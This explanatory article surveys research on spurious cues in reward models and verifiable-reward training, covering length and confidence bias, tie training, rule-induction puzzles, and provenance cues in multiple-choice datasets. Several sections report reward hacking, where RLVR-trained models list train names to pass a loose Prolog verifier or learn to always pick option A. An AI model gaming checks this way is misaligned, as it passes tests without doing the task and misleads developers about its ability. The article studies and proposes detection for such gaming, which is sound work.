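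A model learns from a tie only if it prefers one of the two answers. In the small linear model, a tie lowers b by ½ × tanh(b/2) on average, which is zero when b is zero. In *Selective Tie Learning*, Moya, Matlia and colleagues (2026) therefore first train a model on ordinary pairs, then pick the ties whose answers it scores most unequally. Accuracy on hotels with reversed correlations was 92.1 percent with 500 ties chosen this way and 74.6 percent with 500 random ties.

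They also tested a literal mark, an emoji. Each pair had a safe response, which was always preferred, and an unsafe one. The safe response usually had more copies of the emoji during training and fewer in the test. Selected ties gave 68.4 percent accuracy and random ties 59.3 percent. Many errors remained with 500 selected ties, even though removing the emojis from a safe response makes an almost perfect tie.

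Another remedy is to add separating examples, in which the better answer lacks the mark. Thornley and colleagues point out that this works only for cues that somebody has identified, and that too many such pairs can make the model penalize the mark. Ties push the mark's weight toward zero but not past it. They also act on every other feature in which the tied answers differ, including features nobody has identified.

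### Finding pairs of equal value

The main difficulty is knowing whether two answers are equally good. In the hotel experiments, a formula gives the value of each hotel, but no such formula exists for an essay or medical advice. Neither paper explains how to build reliable ties from ordinary preference data.

Thornley and colleagues suggest letting annotators mark two responses as about equally good, and keeping those pairs for training. Developers could also use a language model to change a response in many ways without changing its quality, and then have people or another model check the result. Ties need not be exact, since in simulations, pairs that differed slightly in quality still reduced the spurious weights, as long as they differed much more in spurious features.

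That result assumes the errors in judging quality are random, but a biased judge makes systematic errors. Suppose a judge favors long answers and rates two answers as equal when the longer one is slightly worse. Training on that tie teaches the model that extra length makes up for lower quality, which is the bias the training was supposed to remove.

A commenter on the post raised a version of this problem. Developers can't observe whether an answer is good, only whether it looks good after a quick or a careful inspection. Training on pairs that tie on careful inspection could make a model rely less on what impresses a hasty judge. The reply conceded that tie training can't take a model beyond the careful judgment. Tie training is still useful where careful judgments are accurate but too expensive to collect for every pair.

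### Length as a real example

The best-known mark in real preference data is length. Longer answers often contain more useful detail, so a preference for them is not necessarily a bias. In one test, *Judging the Judges* (2026) had AI judges compare a response with a version that elaborated on it without adding facts. Three judges preferred the longer version, with scores from +0.24 to +0.44, where 0 means no preference. They also nearly always preferred a complete response to a truncated one. A judge could show both preferences by looking only at length or by valuing thoroughness. Claude gave clearer evidence of judging quality, because it slightly preferred the shorter response in the first test (−0.12) but chose the complete one 96 percent of the time in the second.

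Fein, Lamparth and colleagues (2026), in *One Bias After Another*, used a better test, in which correctness settles which answer should win. For each of a set of school math problems, they compared a wrong answer with a concise correct answer of similar length, and then with a correct answer more than twice as long. A reward model that doesn't care about length should choose the correct answer equally often in both comparisons. All five reward models they tested failed this test, but not in the same direction. These are the results for two of them, in percent:

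| Reward model | Chose the concise correct answer | Chose the long correct answer |
|---|---|---|
| DeBERTa (older) | 49.5 | 83.7 |
| AllenAI-Llama-8B (newer) | 81.2 | 56.2 |

When the lengths were similar, the older model could not distinguish correct answers from wrong ones, so its 83.7 percent comes almost entirely from favouring length. The newer model could, but it often chose a wrong answer over a long correct one. Fein and colleagues attribute this to training data that developers had selected to eliminate the preference for long answers. The rewriting may have changed more than length, but several of the newer models penalised the long answers, so it is no longer generally true that models prefer long answers.

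Removing the preference for length can also strengthen another bias. In *Reward Bias Substitution*, Lamparth, Fein and colleagues (2026) trained a 3-billion-parameter Llama model by reinforcement learning and subtracted 4 or 8 points of reward for every 100 tokens. The model's answers became shorter, but it also expressed more confidence and gave fewer correct answers to open-ended trivia questions. Its multiple-choice scores did not change. Without the penalty, its confidence and accuracy stayed where they had been before training, so the penalty caused both changes.

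Part of the effect may be direct, because expressing doubt makes an answer longer. Reward models also tend to penalize expressions of doubt. In tests by Fein and colleagues, they chose the correct answer 22.6 percent less often on average when it began by admitting uncertainty. A model that can no longer raise its reward by writing more may still be able to raise it by sounding sure.

Lamparth and colleagues also reviewed 30 published works on reducing such biases and found none with enough evidence that it had removed a bias rather than shifted it to another feature. They prove that scores on a fixed set of responses can't distinguish the two, even if the true quality of each response is known. They recommend examining the answers that the corrected reward favours, either by training a model with it or by sampling several answers from an existing model and keeping the one with the highest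 reward. They also recommend measuring the correctness of these answers along with several other features, such as length, confidence and flattery. Tied pairs that differ in many ways might avoid shifting the bias, but the tie-training experiments used hotels and emojis and did not test this.

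## Rule-finding puzzles that a list of answers can pass

The reward models in the previous section picked up biases toward features such as length and confidence. In RLVR, a program replaces the reward model and rewards such features only if someone programmed it to. But the program can still pass answers its makers did not want, especially when a question has more than one right answer.

SimpleLogic problems give the solver rules, and the solver works out what follows from them. In rule induction, the solver instead sees labeled examples and has to find a general rule that produces the labels. A few examples rarely fit only one rule, so whoever grades the answers has to decide how to treat the other rules that fit.

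### How examples narrow the choice

*MATHEMAGIC* (O'Brien, Haddow and colleagues, 2025) generates arithmetic questions in which the usual rules have changed. For instance, the plus sign may mean multiplication, or every result may be too high by a fixed amount. The model sees some solved examples and has to answer a new question using the same hidden rule.

Suppose the only solved example is 5 + 3 = 15. Reading the plus sign as multiplication fits it, and so does adding 7 to the sum. For the question 2 + 6, these rules give 12 and 15. A second example, 4 + 2 = 8, would fit the multiplication rule but not the other, which gives 13.

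O'Brien and colleagues rechecked every answer that differed from the hidden rule's to find out how often it came from a different rule that also fit the examples. They had another model, Gemini 3.5 Flash, turn the tested model's explanation into a Python function without seeing the examples or the question. If the function reproduced all the solved examples and the tested model's answer, they counted that answer as correct. This raised GPT-5's score by 59 points with one example but made almost no difference with 16 or more. The result is consistent with the survival calculation in the opening section, since few of the rules that models come up with agree with the hidden one 16 times in a row.

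A model can also get the expected answer from the wrong rule. For example, 2 + 2 is 4 whether one adds or multiplies. Because of such overlaps, a model that ignored the examples and used ordinary arithmetic would score about 20 percent.

### Three ways to grade an answer

A grader can insist on one reference rule, accept any rule that fits, or prefer the simplest. Sun and Saparov (2025) score answers in all three ways in *Do Language Models Follow Occam's Razor?* Their dataset, INABHYD, describes invented kinds of creature and how they are related, then asks for hypotheses that explain some observations. In part of one puzzle, Nicole, Sharon and Raymond are gergits, and every gergit is a dalpist. The observations are that all three individuals are "moderate", and the reference answer is that every gergit is moderate.

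To measure simplicity, they count how often each hypothesis appears in the proofs of the observations:

quality = (average uses per proposed hypothesis) / (average uses per reference hypothesis).

The quality is 0 if any observation remains unexplained. In the worked example, three reference hypotheses are used three times each, for an average of 3. A model proposes five hypotheses, which are used 3, 3, 2, 1 and 1 times, for an average of 2. The quality is therefore 2/3, or 0.67.

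Here is how the three methods would grade some answers to the gergit puzzle:

| Answer | Matches the reference | Explains the observations | Quality |
|---|---|---|---|
| Every gergit is moderate | yes | yes | 1 |
| Every dalpist is moderate | no | yes | 1 |
| Nicole is moderate, Sharon is moderate, Raymond is moderate | no | yes | 0.33 |

Requiring the reference answer means rejecting "every dalpist is moderate", although nothing in this part of the puzzle contradicts it. If any answer that fits the observations is accepted, the bottom answer passes too, even though it only repeats them. That answer gets a much lower quality score than the others because each of its three hypotheses explains only itself. But the score doesn't distinguish the rule about gergits from the rule about dalpists, since both explain the same three observations.

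Preferring the simplest rule also assumes that the hidden rule is simple. Sun and Saparov made sure of this by choosing references that need as few new assumptions as possible, but a rule in real data may be complicated. To compare the score with human choices, they had three annotators pick the best of three hypotheses for each of 100 questions. The majority's choice had the highest quality score 79 percent of the time, while choosing by length alone matched the majority's choice 51 percent of the time. But the instructions told the annotators to favor concise explanations, so their agreement shows that the score captures conciseness and doesn't show that concise explanations are more often true.

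The models Sun and Saparov tested explained all the observations much more often than they found the reference hypotheses, and the gap remained for OpenAI's o3 and GPT-5.4. The models' most common mistake was to include unnecessary hypotheses, such as adding "every dropant is rainy" to "every gomper is rainy" when all dropants are gompers. Sometimes they repeated an observation, which Sun and Saparov treat as a valid but low-quality hypothesis.

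### A list of trains

During evaluation, repeating an observation only affects a score, but if a training program rewards it, the model may learn to do so more often. In *LLMs Gaming Verifiers*, Helff, Delfosse and colleagues (2026) studied this with puzzles about trains.

The puzzles come from SLR-Bench, a benchmark for testing and training models that Helff, Omar and colleagues present in *SLR* (2025). Each puzzle describes some trains and the cars they pull, with properties such as color and length, and says which trains go east and which go west. The model has to write a rule in Prolog, a logic programming language, that identifies the eastbound trains. The puzzles have 20 levels of difficulty, and those at the easiest level have only one train going in each direction.

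The verifier runs the model's answer and checks that it makes every eastbound train eastbound and no westbound one. It does not compare the answer with the hidden rule, because the same rule can take many forms. It therefore accepts any consistent answer. Helff, Delfosse and colleagues show the weakness of this with two trains:

| Train | Car | Color | Direction |
|---|---|---|---|
| train0 | car0 | red | east |
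| train1 | car1 | blue | west |

The intended rule is "a train is eastbound if it carries a red car". The answer "train0 is eastbound" also passes because it gets train0 right and doesn't make train1 eastbound, though it doesn't cover any other train.

Models gave longer versions of this answer to harder puzzles. GPT-5-mini, for example, answered one puzzle by listing train0 to train9 as eastbound. GPT-5 once wrote something that looked more like a rule, saying that a train is eastbound if it has any of several named cars, from car0_1 to car10_1. Each car belongs to only one train, so this answer also just lists trains.

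### Renaming the trains

To detect such answers, Helff and colleagues devised isomorphic perturbation testing. ("Isomorphic" means having the same structure.) It works as follows:

1. The model solves the puzzle once.
2. The verifier checks the answer against the original puzzle.
3. A program gives every train and car a new name. Here, train0 becomes t1, car0 becomes c1, train1 becomes t2 and car1 becomes c2. The properties stay the same, so c1 is still red and t1 still goes east.
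4. The verifier checks the same answer against the renamed puzzle. The model doesn't get to revise it.
5. An answer that passes the original check but fails the renamed one counts as a shortcut.

| Answer | Original names | New names |
|---|---|---|
| A train is eastbound if it carries a red car | pass | pass |
| train0 is eastbound | pass | fail |
| A train is eastbound if it has car0 | pass | fail |

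The test needs only the final answer, so it also works on commercial models whose weights and reasoning are secret. It doesn't need the hidden rule either, and it accepts any consistent rule about the trains' properties. *When Confidence Rises Too Early* (2026) applies the same idea to other kinds of task, counting an answer as a shortcut if it passes a verifier with a known loophole but fails once the loophole is closed.

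### Which models gave lists

Helff and colleagues gave each model 1,000 puzzles, 50 from each level. The table shows some of the results. "Solved" means the answer passed both checks.

| Model | Solved, levels 16–20 | Lists, levels 1–10 | Lists, levels 11–15 | Lists, levels 16–20 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 50% | 0 | 3 | 1 |
| GPT-5-mini, high effort | 44% | 1 | 23 | 59 |
| GPT-5-mini, medium effort | 23% | 0 | 14 | 18 |
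| GPT-5-mini, low effort | 8% | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| GPT-5-nano | 3% | 37 | 147 | 184 |
| OLMo-3.1 32B | 2% | 3 | 3 | 7 |
| OLMo-3 32B | 2% | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| GPT-5 chat (no RLVR) | 14% | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Across all models, they count 40 lists on the ten easier levels and 458 on the ten harder ones, though their totals differ by one from the sums of their breakdown. GPT-5-nano produced nearly three quarters of the lists. Without it, the breakdown gives 4 lists on the easier levels and 128 on the harder ones, so the trend does not depend on that model.

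None of the models without RLVR produced any lists. These included GPT-4o, GPT-4.5 and three Ministral models, which do reason in writing. Helff and colleagues conclude that the behavior is specific to models trained with RLVR, but not all such models showed it. OLMo-3 32B and a smaller OLMo-3 model also had RLVR and gave no lists. The research group's page about the test, AIML-TUDA's *Isomorphic Perturbation Testing (IPT)*, more cautiously attributes the behavior to "some LLMs". The comparison is also weakened because Helff and colleagues had to presume how OpenAI trained its models, and because only about half of the Ministral models' answers were valid Prolog, so some attempts at a list may have gone uncounted.

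The two larger OLMo models allow a closer comparison because, according to Helff and colleagues, their training differed only in that OLMo-3.1 had a longer period of RLVR. They report that OLMo-3.1 gave lists for 13 of 1,000 puzzles and OLMo-3 gave none. The difference is small but in the same direction.

With GPT-5-mini, the total rose from 0 to 32 to 84 as reasoning effort went from low to medium to high. The model also solved many more puzzles, so extra effort did not simply replace reasoning with lists. Among the puzzles it failed to solve on levels 11 to 20, it gave lists for none at low effort, about 10 percent at medium and about 40 percent at high. It seems to have fallen back on a list when it could not find a rule.

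RLVR could easily teach such a fallback, since it usually scores responses to the same question relative to one another. A list has little advantage on an easy puzzle, where most responses give a correct rule and earn the reward. But on a hard puzzle where every attempted rule is wrong, only a list earns any reward, so training makes lists more likely.

### Two runs with different verifiers

The models differ in many other ways, so comparing them can't show that a loose verifier caused the lists. Helff and colleagues therefore trained a 7-billion-parameter OLMo-3 model twice on SLR-Bench, each time starting from a version that had been through SFT and DPO but not RLVR. The runs differed only in that one used the ordinary verifier and the other used the renamed puzzles.

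With the ordinary verifier, the model's scores on the original and renamed puzzles rose together for about 250 steps. After that, its score on the original puzzles kept rising while its score on the renamed ones leveled off. By step 500 the gap was about 3.5 points out of 10. In the run with the renamed puzzles, the gap stayed close to zero.

This is good evidence that training with the ordinary verifier can teach a model to give lists, although it comes from a single pair of runs on a small model. The released version of this OLMo model was trained with RLVR but gave no lists, so RLVR teaches a model to give them only if the training includes tasks where a list earns reward.

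It is less clear what the model in the other run learned. The gap measures only answers that depend on names, which that run never rewarded, so a gap near zero is unsurprising. The model could still have learned to write rules that fit the given trains by accident.

### Wrong rules that survive renaming

Suppose the puzzle also gives the length of each car, and train0's red car is short and train1's blue car is long. The rule "a train is eastbound if it has a short car" now fits both trains. It still fits after renaming, because the renamed trains have the same cars. If the hidden rule is about red cars, the short-car rule is wrong, but renaming the trains can't reveal that.

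A new train can expose the mistake if the hidden rule and the short-car rule classify it differently. For example, a train with a long red car is eastbound under the hidden rule but not under the short-car rule. A train with a short blue car would also work. Randomly chosen trains would soon expose the mistake too, because the two rules disagree on half of all trains if each has one car and the generator chooses evenly among five colors and two lengths. New trains also expose lists of answers, which never classify a new train as eastbound.

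Unlike renaming, this method needs the hidden rule to label the new trains. It also raises the fairness problem again. Someone who sees only a short red car going east and a long blue car going west has no reason to prefer color to length. If the separating trains appear only in a secret test, the grader in effect accepts only one reference rule, and the solver has to guess which. It is fairer to put those trains in the puzzle. SLR-Bench does something like this on its first five levels, where the eastbound and westbound trains are nearly identical except for the properties that the hidden rule uses. From level 6 on, the generator picks the trains' properties at random.

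*INDUCTION* (Batzoglou, 2026) chooses examples that eliminate specific wrong rules, whereas Phua's generator only made its false cues uninformative. The puzzles are more abstract than the trains. Each one shows several small "worlds" of objects with properties and relations, with some of the objects marked, and the solver must find one logical formula that picks out the marked objects in every world. The generator keeps a pool of about 1,500 rival formulas, including slightly altered versions of the correct ones. It accepts a new world only if that world rules out at least one rival that fit all the earlier worlds.

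### Newer models and patchwork rules

The models in the renaming test date from 2025 or earlier, but Batzoglou's puzzles provide newer evidence about a related failure. The formulas in these puzzles can't name particular objects, so a model can't simply list the marked ones, and renaming the objects wouldn't expose the failure. A model can still approximate a list by describing the marked objects in each world separately and joining the descriptions with "or".

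Newer models often write such patchworks. In *Hypothesis Frontier*, Batzoglou (2026) tested them on 64 especially difficult puzzles. With up to six attempts at each, GPT-5.6 Sol found a formula that fit all the given labels in 78.1 percent of the puzzles, but it found one that was also right for every object in a set of new worlds in only 29.7 percent. More than 60 percent of the formulas that fit the examples therefore failed on new ones. When a program repaired and shortened formulas between attempts, Claude Fable 5 fit the given labels in 75 percent of the puzzles and the new worlds as well in 26.6 percent. For Kimi K3, the figures were 48.4 and 23.4 percent.

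These figures show that a check on the given examples accepts many wrong rules even when the rules cannot use names, and that this did not end with the GPT-5 generation. They do not show that the models were exploiting a verifier, because a model that tries to find the pattern and fails may also produce a formula full of special cases.

A formula's length is a good indicator of whether it will fail on new worlds. In the original benchmark, Batzoglou compared compact and bloated formulas that different models had written for the same puzzle, leaving out exact copies of the hidden formula. The compact ones were right on 86.9 percent of new worlds and the bloated ones on 12.5 percent. On the newer test, every formula no longer than the hidden one was right on all the new worlds, compared with at most 1.7 percent of formulas that were more than 25 symbols longer.

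This supports preferring simple rules, but shortening a bad formula does little to improve it. A program that removed unnecessary parts cut the average formula length on the 64 hard puzzles from 128 to 98 symbols, but the share of formulas that held in all the new worlds rose only from 18.9 to 20.0 percent. A short formula is usually right because its author found the pattern, and trimming a formula that was pieced together case by case mostly doesn't supply that pattern.

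Solvers can also look for separating examples themselves. *FALSIFYBENCH* (2026) tests this with a game based on a classic psychology experiment, in which people see 2, 4, 6 and propose further triples to discover the rule behind them. The game uses words and their meanings instead of numbers. Of 12 models, those that tried to disprove their own guesses did better than those that tried to confirm them, though none came close to the best possible play. In the games they lost, models were more likely to propose rules about surface features of the words.

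### Testing the verifier before training

Developers can look for loopholes in a verifier before a model learns to exploit them. *Before the Model Learns the Bug* (Ray, 2026) generates many deliberately bad answers and compares how a loose verifier and a stricter one score them. One loose math verifier, which took the first number in a response as the answer, accepted 83 percent of wrong responses on average. A simple search that kept whatever this kind of verifier rewarded reached an average reward of 0.97, but only 15 percent of its responses were correct.

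Ray also tested existing software, including the open-source checker math-verify. It accepted 10 of 60 responses that should have failed by Ray's standard, all of which mentioned the right value without presenting it as the final answer. A stricter checker accepted none of them, but it could parse only 76 of the 100 responses, compared with 90 for math-verify. The stricter checker didn't reject any of the 40 correct responses, but Ray warns that a verifier that is too strict may reject valid answers in an unexpected format. That would be a serious problem for rule-finding, where a correct rule can be written in many ways.

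One handwritten list would have been enough to reveal the loophole in the train puzzles, but somebody has to think of trying it. The bad answers in Ray's tests came from a catalog of known mistakes, and a model in training can make mistakes that aren't in it.

### Is a list a wrong answer?

A list of answers solves the puzzle under SLR-Bench's formal definition. A solution is any set of statements that, together with the description of the trains, implies that the eastbound trains are eastbound and does not imply that any westbound train is eastbound. The definition sets no requirement for trains outside the puzzle. Sun and Saparov, who use a similar standard for validity, classify repeated observations as poor hypotheses rather than as cheating.

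The prompt also requires a rule of the form "eastbound(Train) :- Body", which applies to any train, and instructs the model to aim for the shortest correct rule. A plain list does not have this form, though it counts as short because the prompt defines length as the number of conditions in the body of the rule, and a list has none. GPT-5's list of cars has the required form but is far from short. The verifier checks neither form nor length.

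Helff and colleagues suggest that GPT-5 may have listed the cars because of pressure to conceal the trick. A simpler explanation is possible, since a model that had no rule but followed the format required by the prompt would write exactly this. Without access to GPT-5's reasoning, we can't tell from its answer which explanation is correct.

A model that gives a list has therefore failed to do what the prompt asked, and its list wouldn't help a user predict the direction of the next train. But the verifier's makers share the blame, because the model produced what earned the reward in the training runs, and changing the verifier was enough to prevent the lists. By contrast, a model that proposes a wrong rule like "has a short car" has followed the prompt if the rule fits every train in the puzzle. The fault then lies with whoever left out the example that would have distinguished that rule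 from the intended one.

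## Multiple-choice questions with one human-written option

A verifier is unlikely to make mistakes on a multiple-choice question, because it only has to compare two letters. A list of answers, which passed in the train puzzles, gets no reward here. But a model can still get the reward without solving the problem if something else reveals the correct option. In one large RLVR dataset, a language model wrote all the wrong options, while the correct one came from an existing text.

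### How a passage becomes a question

Lu, Acuna and colleagues (2026), in *Golden Goose*, present GooseReason-0.7M, a set of over 700,000 questions about math, programming and science. Much of the text that contains good reasoning, such as proofs and textbook explanations, has no short answer that a program can check. Their method makes it checkable in four steps:

1. GPT-5 reads a problem with its worked solution and picks several consecutive steps that matter.
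2. It replaces them with a blank. The removed text becomes the correct option.
3. It writes at least ten wrong options, under instructions to make them plausible and similar to the removed text in style and length.
4. The model in training sees the options in random order and has to choose the one that fills the blank.

One question is about why copper sulfate solution turns dark blue on contact with ammonia. The blank replaces a reaction in which ammonia takes a hydrogen ion from water. In one of the wrong options, ammonia gives up a hydrogen ion instead.

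Two rules therefore fit every label, "choose the right answer" and "choose the human-written text".

"Human-written" is not quite accurate, though. The programming solutions came from another language model. The math solutions came from an online forum, but according to *Leveraging Online Olympiad-Level Math Problems for LLMS Training and Contamination-Resistant Evaluation*, models such as Qwen 2.5 72B had rewritten them step by step. The rival rule that fits the whole dataset is therefore "choose the option that GPT-5 didn't write", which still depends on where the option's text came from.

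### Can simple statistics find the correct option?

Xin (2026), in *When a Data Artifact Isn't a Shortcut*, audited the dataset in two stages. The first tests whether the correct options differ from the wrong ones in ways a program can measure without understanding the text. Xin computed five numbers for each option: the share of rare words, the unevenness of word lengths, the unevenness of sentence lengths, the unpredictability of the characters, and how far the mix of parts of speech departs from a reference mix. Xin then tried to identify the correct options from these numbers with two kinds of classifier: logistic regression, which uses a weighted sum of the five, and boosted trees, which combine many small decision trees and can fit much more irregular patterns.

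Xin reports the results as AUROC, the probability that the classifier scores a randomly chosen correct option higher than a randomly chosen wrong one. Suppose two correct options score 0.7 and 0.4, and three wrong ones score 0.6, 0.3 and 0.2. The correct option scores higher in five of the six possible pairs, so the AUROC is 5/6, or 0.83. Random scores would give about 0.5.

| Subject | Boosted trees | Logistic regression |
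|---|---|---|
| All | 0.562 | 0.551 |
| Math | 0.584 | 0.598 |
| Science | 0.583 | 0.569 |
| Programming | 0.416 | 0.503 |

An AUROC of 0.562 would help a test-taker only slightly. If the scores of correct and wrong options follow bell curves of equal width, their centers are only 0.22 standard deviations apart. A program that picks the highest-scoring of four options would be right about 31 percent of the time, compared with 25 percent for random guessing. With nine options, the number that Lu and colleagues favor, it would be right about 15 percent of the time, compared with 11 percent for guessing.

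This is a lower bound, because a language model reading the options can use far more than five statistics. It is also unclear whether the classifiers detected origin, because every correct option differs from the wrong ones in both origin and correctness, and correctness can affect style. In a cybersecurity question that Lu and colleagues made by the same method, something "always" happens according to one wrong option, and an attacker can block "any file at all" according to another. A person writing false statements might exaggerate in the same way.

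### Why the programming score fell below chance

Xin checked ten programming questions by hand. In all ten, the wrong options were copies of the correct code with one token changed, such as < turned into >, or a loop that ran one step too far. This is good evidence that the pattern is common, but the true share could be as low as about 74 percent, since that share would still give ten out of ten roughly 5 percent of the time (0.74^10 ≈ 0.05). Lu and colleagues print an example in which some wrong options differ from the right one by more than a token.

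Xin concludes that the two classes have nearly identical statistics, which leaves the classifier little to learn. That explains the 0.503 from logistic regression but not the 0.416 from boosted trees. Luck can't explain the 0.416 either, because there are over 100,000 options. Reversing the scores would give 0.584, as high as the result in math.

A more likely explanation is that options from the same question ended up in both the training and the test portion. If a correct option is in the test portion, all its near-copies in the training portion are wrong, so trees that have memorised them give it a low score. A wrong option in the test portion scores higher because its near-copies usually include the correct one. Logistic regression can't memorise individual questions like this. Keeping all the options of a question in the same portion would show whether this is the cause.

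One-token changes also create a cue that no classifier looking at one option at a time could find. Here is an invented question:

| Option | Tokens that differ from each of the other three | Total |
|---|---|---|
| while i < n: i += 1 (correct) | 1, 1, 1 | 3 |
| while i > n: i += 1 | 1, 2, 2 | 5 |
| while i < m: i += 1 | 1, 2, 2 | 5 |
| while i < n: i += 2 | 1, 2, 2 | 5 |

Each wrong option is one change away from the correct one but two changes away from the other wrong ones. A model can therefore find the right answer without knowing any programming, by choosing the option most like the others.

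### Testing whether a trained model uses the cue

In the second stage, Xin tested whether RLVR teaches a model to use provenance. Xin made a control version of the data in which another model, Qwen2.5-3B, paraphrased every option, right and wrong. For programming, it only renamed variables and changed the formatting and comments, because a full paraphrase might have repaired the deliberate errors. Xin then trained Qwen3-1.7B once on the original data and once on the control version, with 1,000 questions per subject each time.

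Both trained models answered 900 new questions, 300 per subject, with four options each. The questions came in three versions:

- The original version keeps the options unchanged.
- The neutralized version paraphrases all of them.
- The adversarial version is the neutralized one with a single wrong option restored to its original wording.

The exploitation gap is the accuracy on the neutralized version minus the accuracy on the adversarial one. Xin reasoned that a model drawn to authentic-looking text would fall for the restored option, so training on the original data should widen the gap. The results, with accuracy in percent, were:

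| Trained on | Original | Neutralized | Adversarial | Exploitation gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original questions | 28.3 | 21.2 | 19.1 | 0.021 |
| Paraphrased questions | 29.9 | 23.3 | 20.7 | 0.027 |

The gap was no larger after training on the original data, so Xin concludes that a detectable cue went unused. The tests with edited SNLI premises showed that this can happen, but this experiment provides little evidence that it did.

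### The restored option is not human text

The restored option is wrong, so GPT-5 wrote it. The adversarial version therefore contains no human-written option that a model might choose.

A model that has fully learned to choose whatever GPT-5 didn't write would guess on the neutralized version, where all four options are Qwen paraphrases, and get 25 percent. On the adversarial version, it could rule out the restored option and guess among the other three, for 33 percent. Its gap would be about −0.08, in the opposite direction from the one Xin was looking for.

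The small positive gaps could simply be because GPT-5's wrong answers are more convincing than a 3-billion-parameter model's paraphrases of them. That would affect both trained models, and both showed a positive gap. Both had a positive gap in programming and science and a slightly negative one in math. Science was the only subject where the gap was larger after training on the original data (0.063 against 0.050), although Xin writes that the control's gap was at least as large there.

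The drop from the original to the neutralized version is a better measure of reliance on the cue, because paraphrasing removes the difference in provenance. The model trained on original questions lost 7.1 points and the model trained on paraphrases lost 6.6, so there is again no sign that training on the original data taught the model to rely on the cue. The paraphrasing probably damaged some questions, since even the model trained on paraphrases did worse on them than on the originals.

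### Too little training and too few questions

On the neutralized questions, both models scored below the 25 percent expected from guessing. Their math scores were only 10.3 and 12.3 percent, too low to be explained by bad luck on 300 questions. The models had to answer within 16 tokens, and an answer with no readable letter presumably counted as wrong. If the rest were guesses, about 59 percent of the first model's math answers would have to be unreadable to produce its 10.3 percent score. The models may also have consistently favored certain wrong options. In either case, they had hardly learned the task, so there was little behavior for a cue to influence.

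Training lasted only 60 steps with a batch size of 8, so it covered at most 480 questions. The model gave two responses to each question, and comparing them teaches it nothing if both are right or both are wrong. A model that guesses among four options gets exactly one of the two right 37.5 percent of the time, which leaves about 180 useful questions.

The gaps are also noisy. If errors on the two versions are independent, the standard error is about 0.019 for each gap and about 0.027 for the difference between them. The observed difference is −0.006, with a 95 percent interval from roughly −0.06 to +0.05. The versions share questions, so a paired analysis would probably be more precise. But each model was trained only once, and the interval doesn't include variation between runs. Xin acknowledges the single runs and the small budget, and says the result doesn't rule out a shortcut emerging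 with longer training.

At most, the audit shows that a short run did not make a small model dramatically more dependent on provenance. Lu and colleagues' benchmark results are better evidence that models learn something other than provenance from these data. They continued training a 1.5-billion-parameter model that had stopped improving. Its science score rose by 3.48 points with GooseReason added and 0.13 without it, and its math score rose by 2.71 points with it and 0.63 without it. Most of the benchmarks were not multiple choice, so recognising GPT-5's style could hardly have helped. The model may still have used provenance on some of the training questions.

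### A cue that models do learn: the position of the answer

RLVR can teach a model to follow a cue in multiple-choice data if the cue is easy enough to learn. In *Measuring Reward Hacking and Reasoning-Answer Decoupling Under Position-Confounded Optimization*, Mishra, Sandhu and Maniyar (2026) trained models on 1,266 school math problems in which the correct answer was always option A, then tested them on problems with the answer in random positions. Qwen2.5-1.5B chose A 99 percent of the time and got about 26 percent right. When trained on the same problems with the options shuffled, it chose A 33 percent of the time and got about 67 percent right. Larger Qwen2.5 models mostly did not pick up the cue and kept their accuracy.

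The models could still do some of the math. In about 29 percent of its answers, the 1.5B model reached the correct number in its written reasoning but then chose the wrong option, usually A. Another 200 steps of training on shuffled problems fixed this in some models but not others. After this extra training, two of the three runs of the 1.5B model still chose A for about 84 percent of a small set of questions on other subjects.

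The cue in that experiment was perfect and deliberate, but language models also create weaker cues by accident. Tang, Duan and Cai (2026), in *Do Large Language Models Plan Answer Positions?*, asked ten models to write multiple-choice questions and mark the correct answers. Llama models tended to put the correct answer at A, Qwen3 and DeepSeek models at B, and Gemini models at B or C. Nearly all the models underused D.

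The imbalance score adds up how far each letter's share of correct answers is from 25 percent. Gemini 3 Pro scored 0.66 on questions about school subjects, and half of that, 0.33, came from letters above 25 percent. If B and C shared that excess equally, each would be correct 41.5 percent of the time, so always answering B would be much better than guessing at random. Asking the models to balance the letters reduced the imbalance, especially for reasoning models, but smaller models still struggled to balance them.

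Tang and colleagues showed that the position cue exists, but they didn't train any model on the questions, so they didn't show that a model would learn it. Shuffling the options, as Lu and colleagues did, removes this cue. Signs that a person wrote one of the options are harder to remove because they are in the text.

### Wrong options that are too easy to reject

Shuffling doesn't help if the wrong options are obviously wrong, because a model can then find the answer by elimination. Guo, Ge and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking Multiple-Choice Questions for RLVR*, describe the chance of choosing the right option after faulty reasoning as

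(1 − λ)s + λ/n,

where n is the number of options, λ is the weight of random guessing, and s is the model's tendency to prefer the right option despite its faulty reasoning. With two options, λ = 0.5 and a weak wrong option that makes s = 0.9, the chance is 0.45 + 0.25 = 0.70. A tempting wrong option that lowers s to 0.3 reduces it to 0.40. Using ten options but leaving s at 0.9 reduces it only to 0.50.

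To test the effect on training, they cut questions from MMLU-Pro, a benchmark with up to ten options, down to the right answer and one wrong one. They measured a wrong option's strength by how often a model chose it when it made a mistake. The table shows accuracy, in percent, on ten-option questions after training:

| Wrong option kept for training | Llama-3.1-8B | Qwen2-7B |
|---|---|---|
| Weakest | 49.4 | 39.9 |
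| Random | 52.4 | 46.7 |
| Strongest | 53.2 | 47.0 |

Weak options clearly did harm, but the strongest options were hardly better than random ones. Training with the weakest options also led to shorter responses, which fits the idea that the models learned to skip the reasoning. A simpler explanation for at least part of the harm is that the models soon answered many of these questions correctly on every attempt, and such questions no longer provide a training signal.

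Guo and colleagues repair weak options by having a model write replacements and keeping those that attract more wrong answers. In a sample of 200 pairs of responses to medical exam questions, this reduced the share of rewards for a right choice with faulty reasoning from 26 to 11 percent. On five medical benchmarks, average accuracy was 42.6 percent for Qwen2-7B and 51.9 percent for Llama-3.1-8B, compared with 40.9 and 49.5 percent after training on the unrepaired questions. (The gains of over 3 points that they highlight are relative to models without this training.)

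The repair keeps the exam's own correct answer and replaces the wrong ones with options written by a model. This creates the same difference in provenance as in GooseReason, a side effect they don't test. A model can also write a "wrong" option that is right. In 4.4 percent of 5,000 questions, at least one candidate option meant the same as the correct answer, such as "thiamine" for "vitamin B1", and a separate check had to remove it.

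### What a stronger audit would need

A better first stage would give a capable language model the options without the passage. This partial-input test could detect differences in style, exaggeration and the pattern of one-token changes, none of which Xin's five statistics fully capture. The model could also compare the options with one another. *Corpus Prevalence of Multiple-Choice Question Options* (2026) reports that wrong options written by different models resemble one another but generally don't resemble those written by people, so a correct option from another source might stand out.

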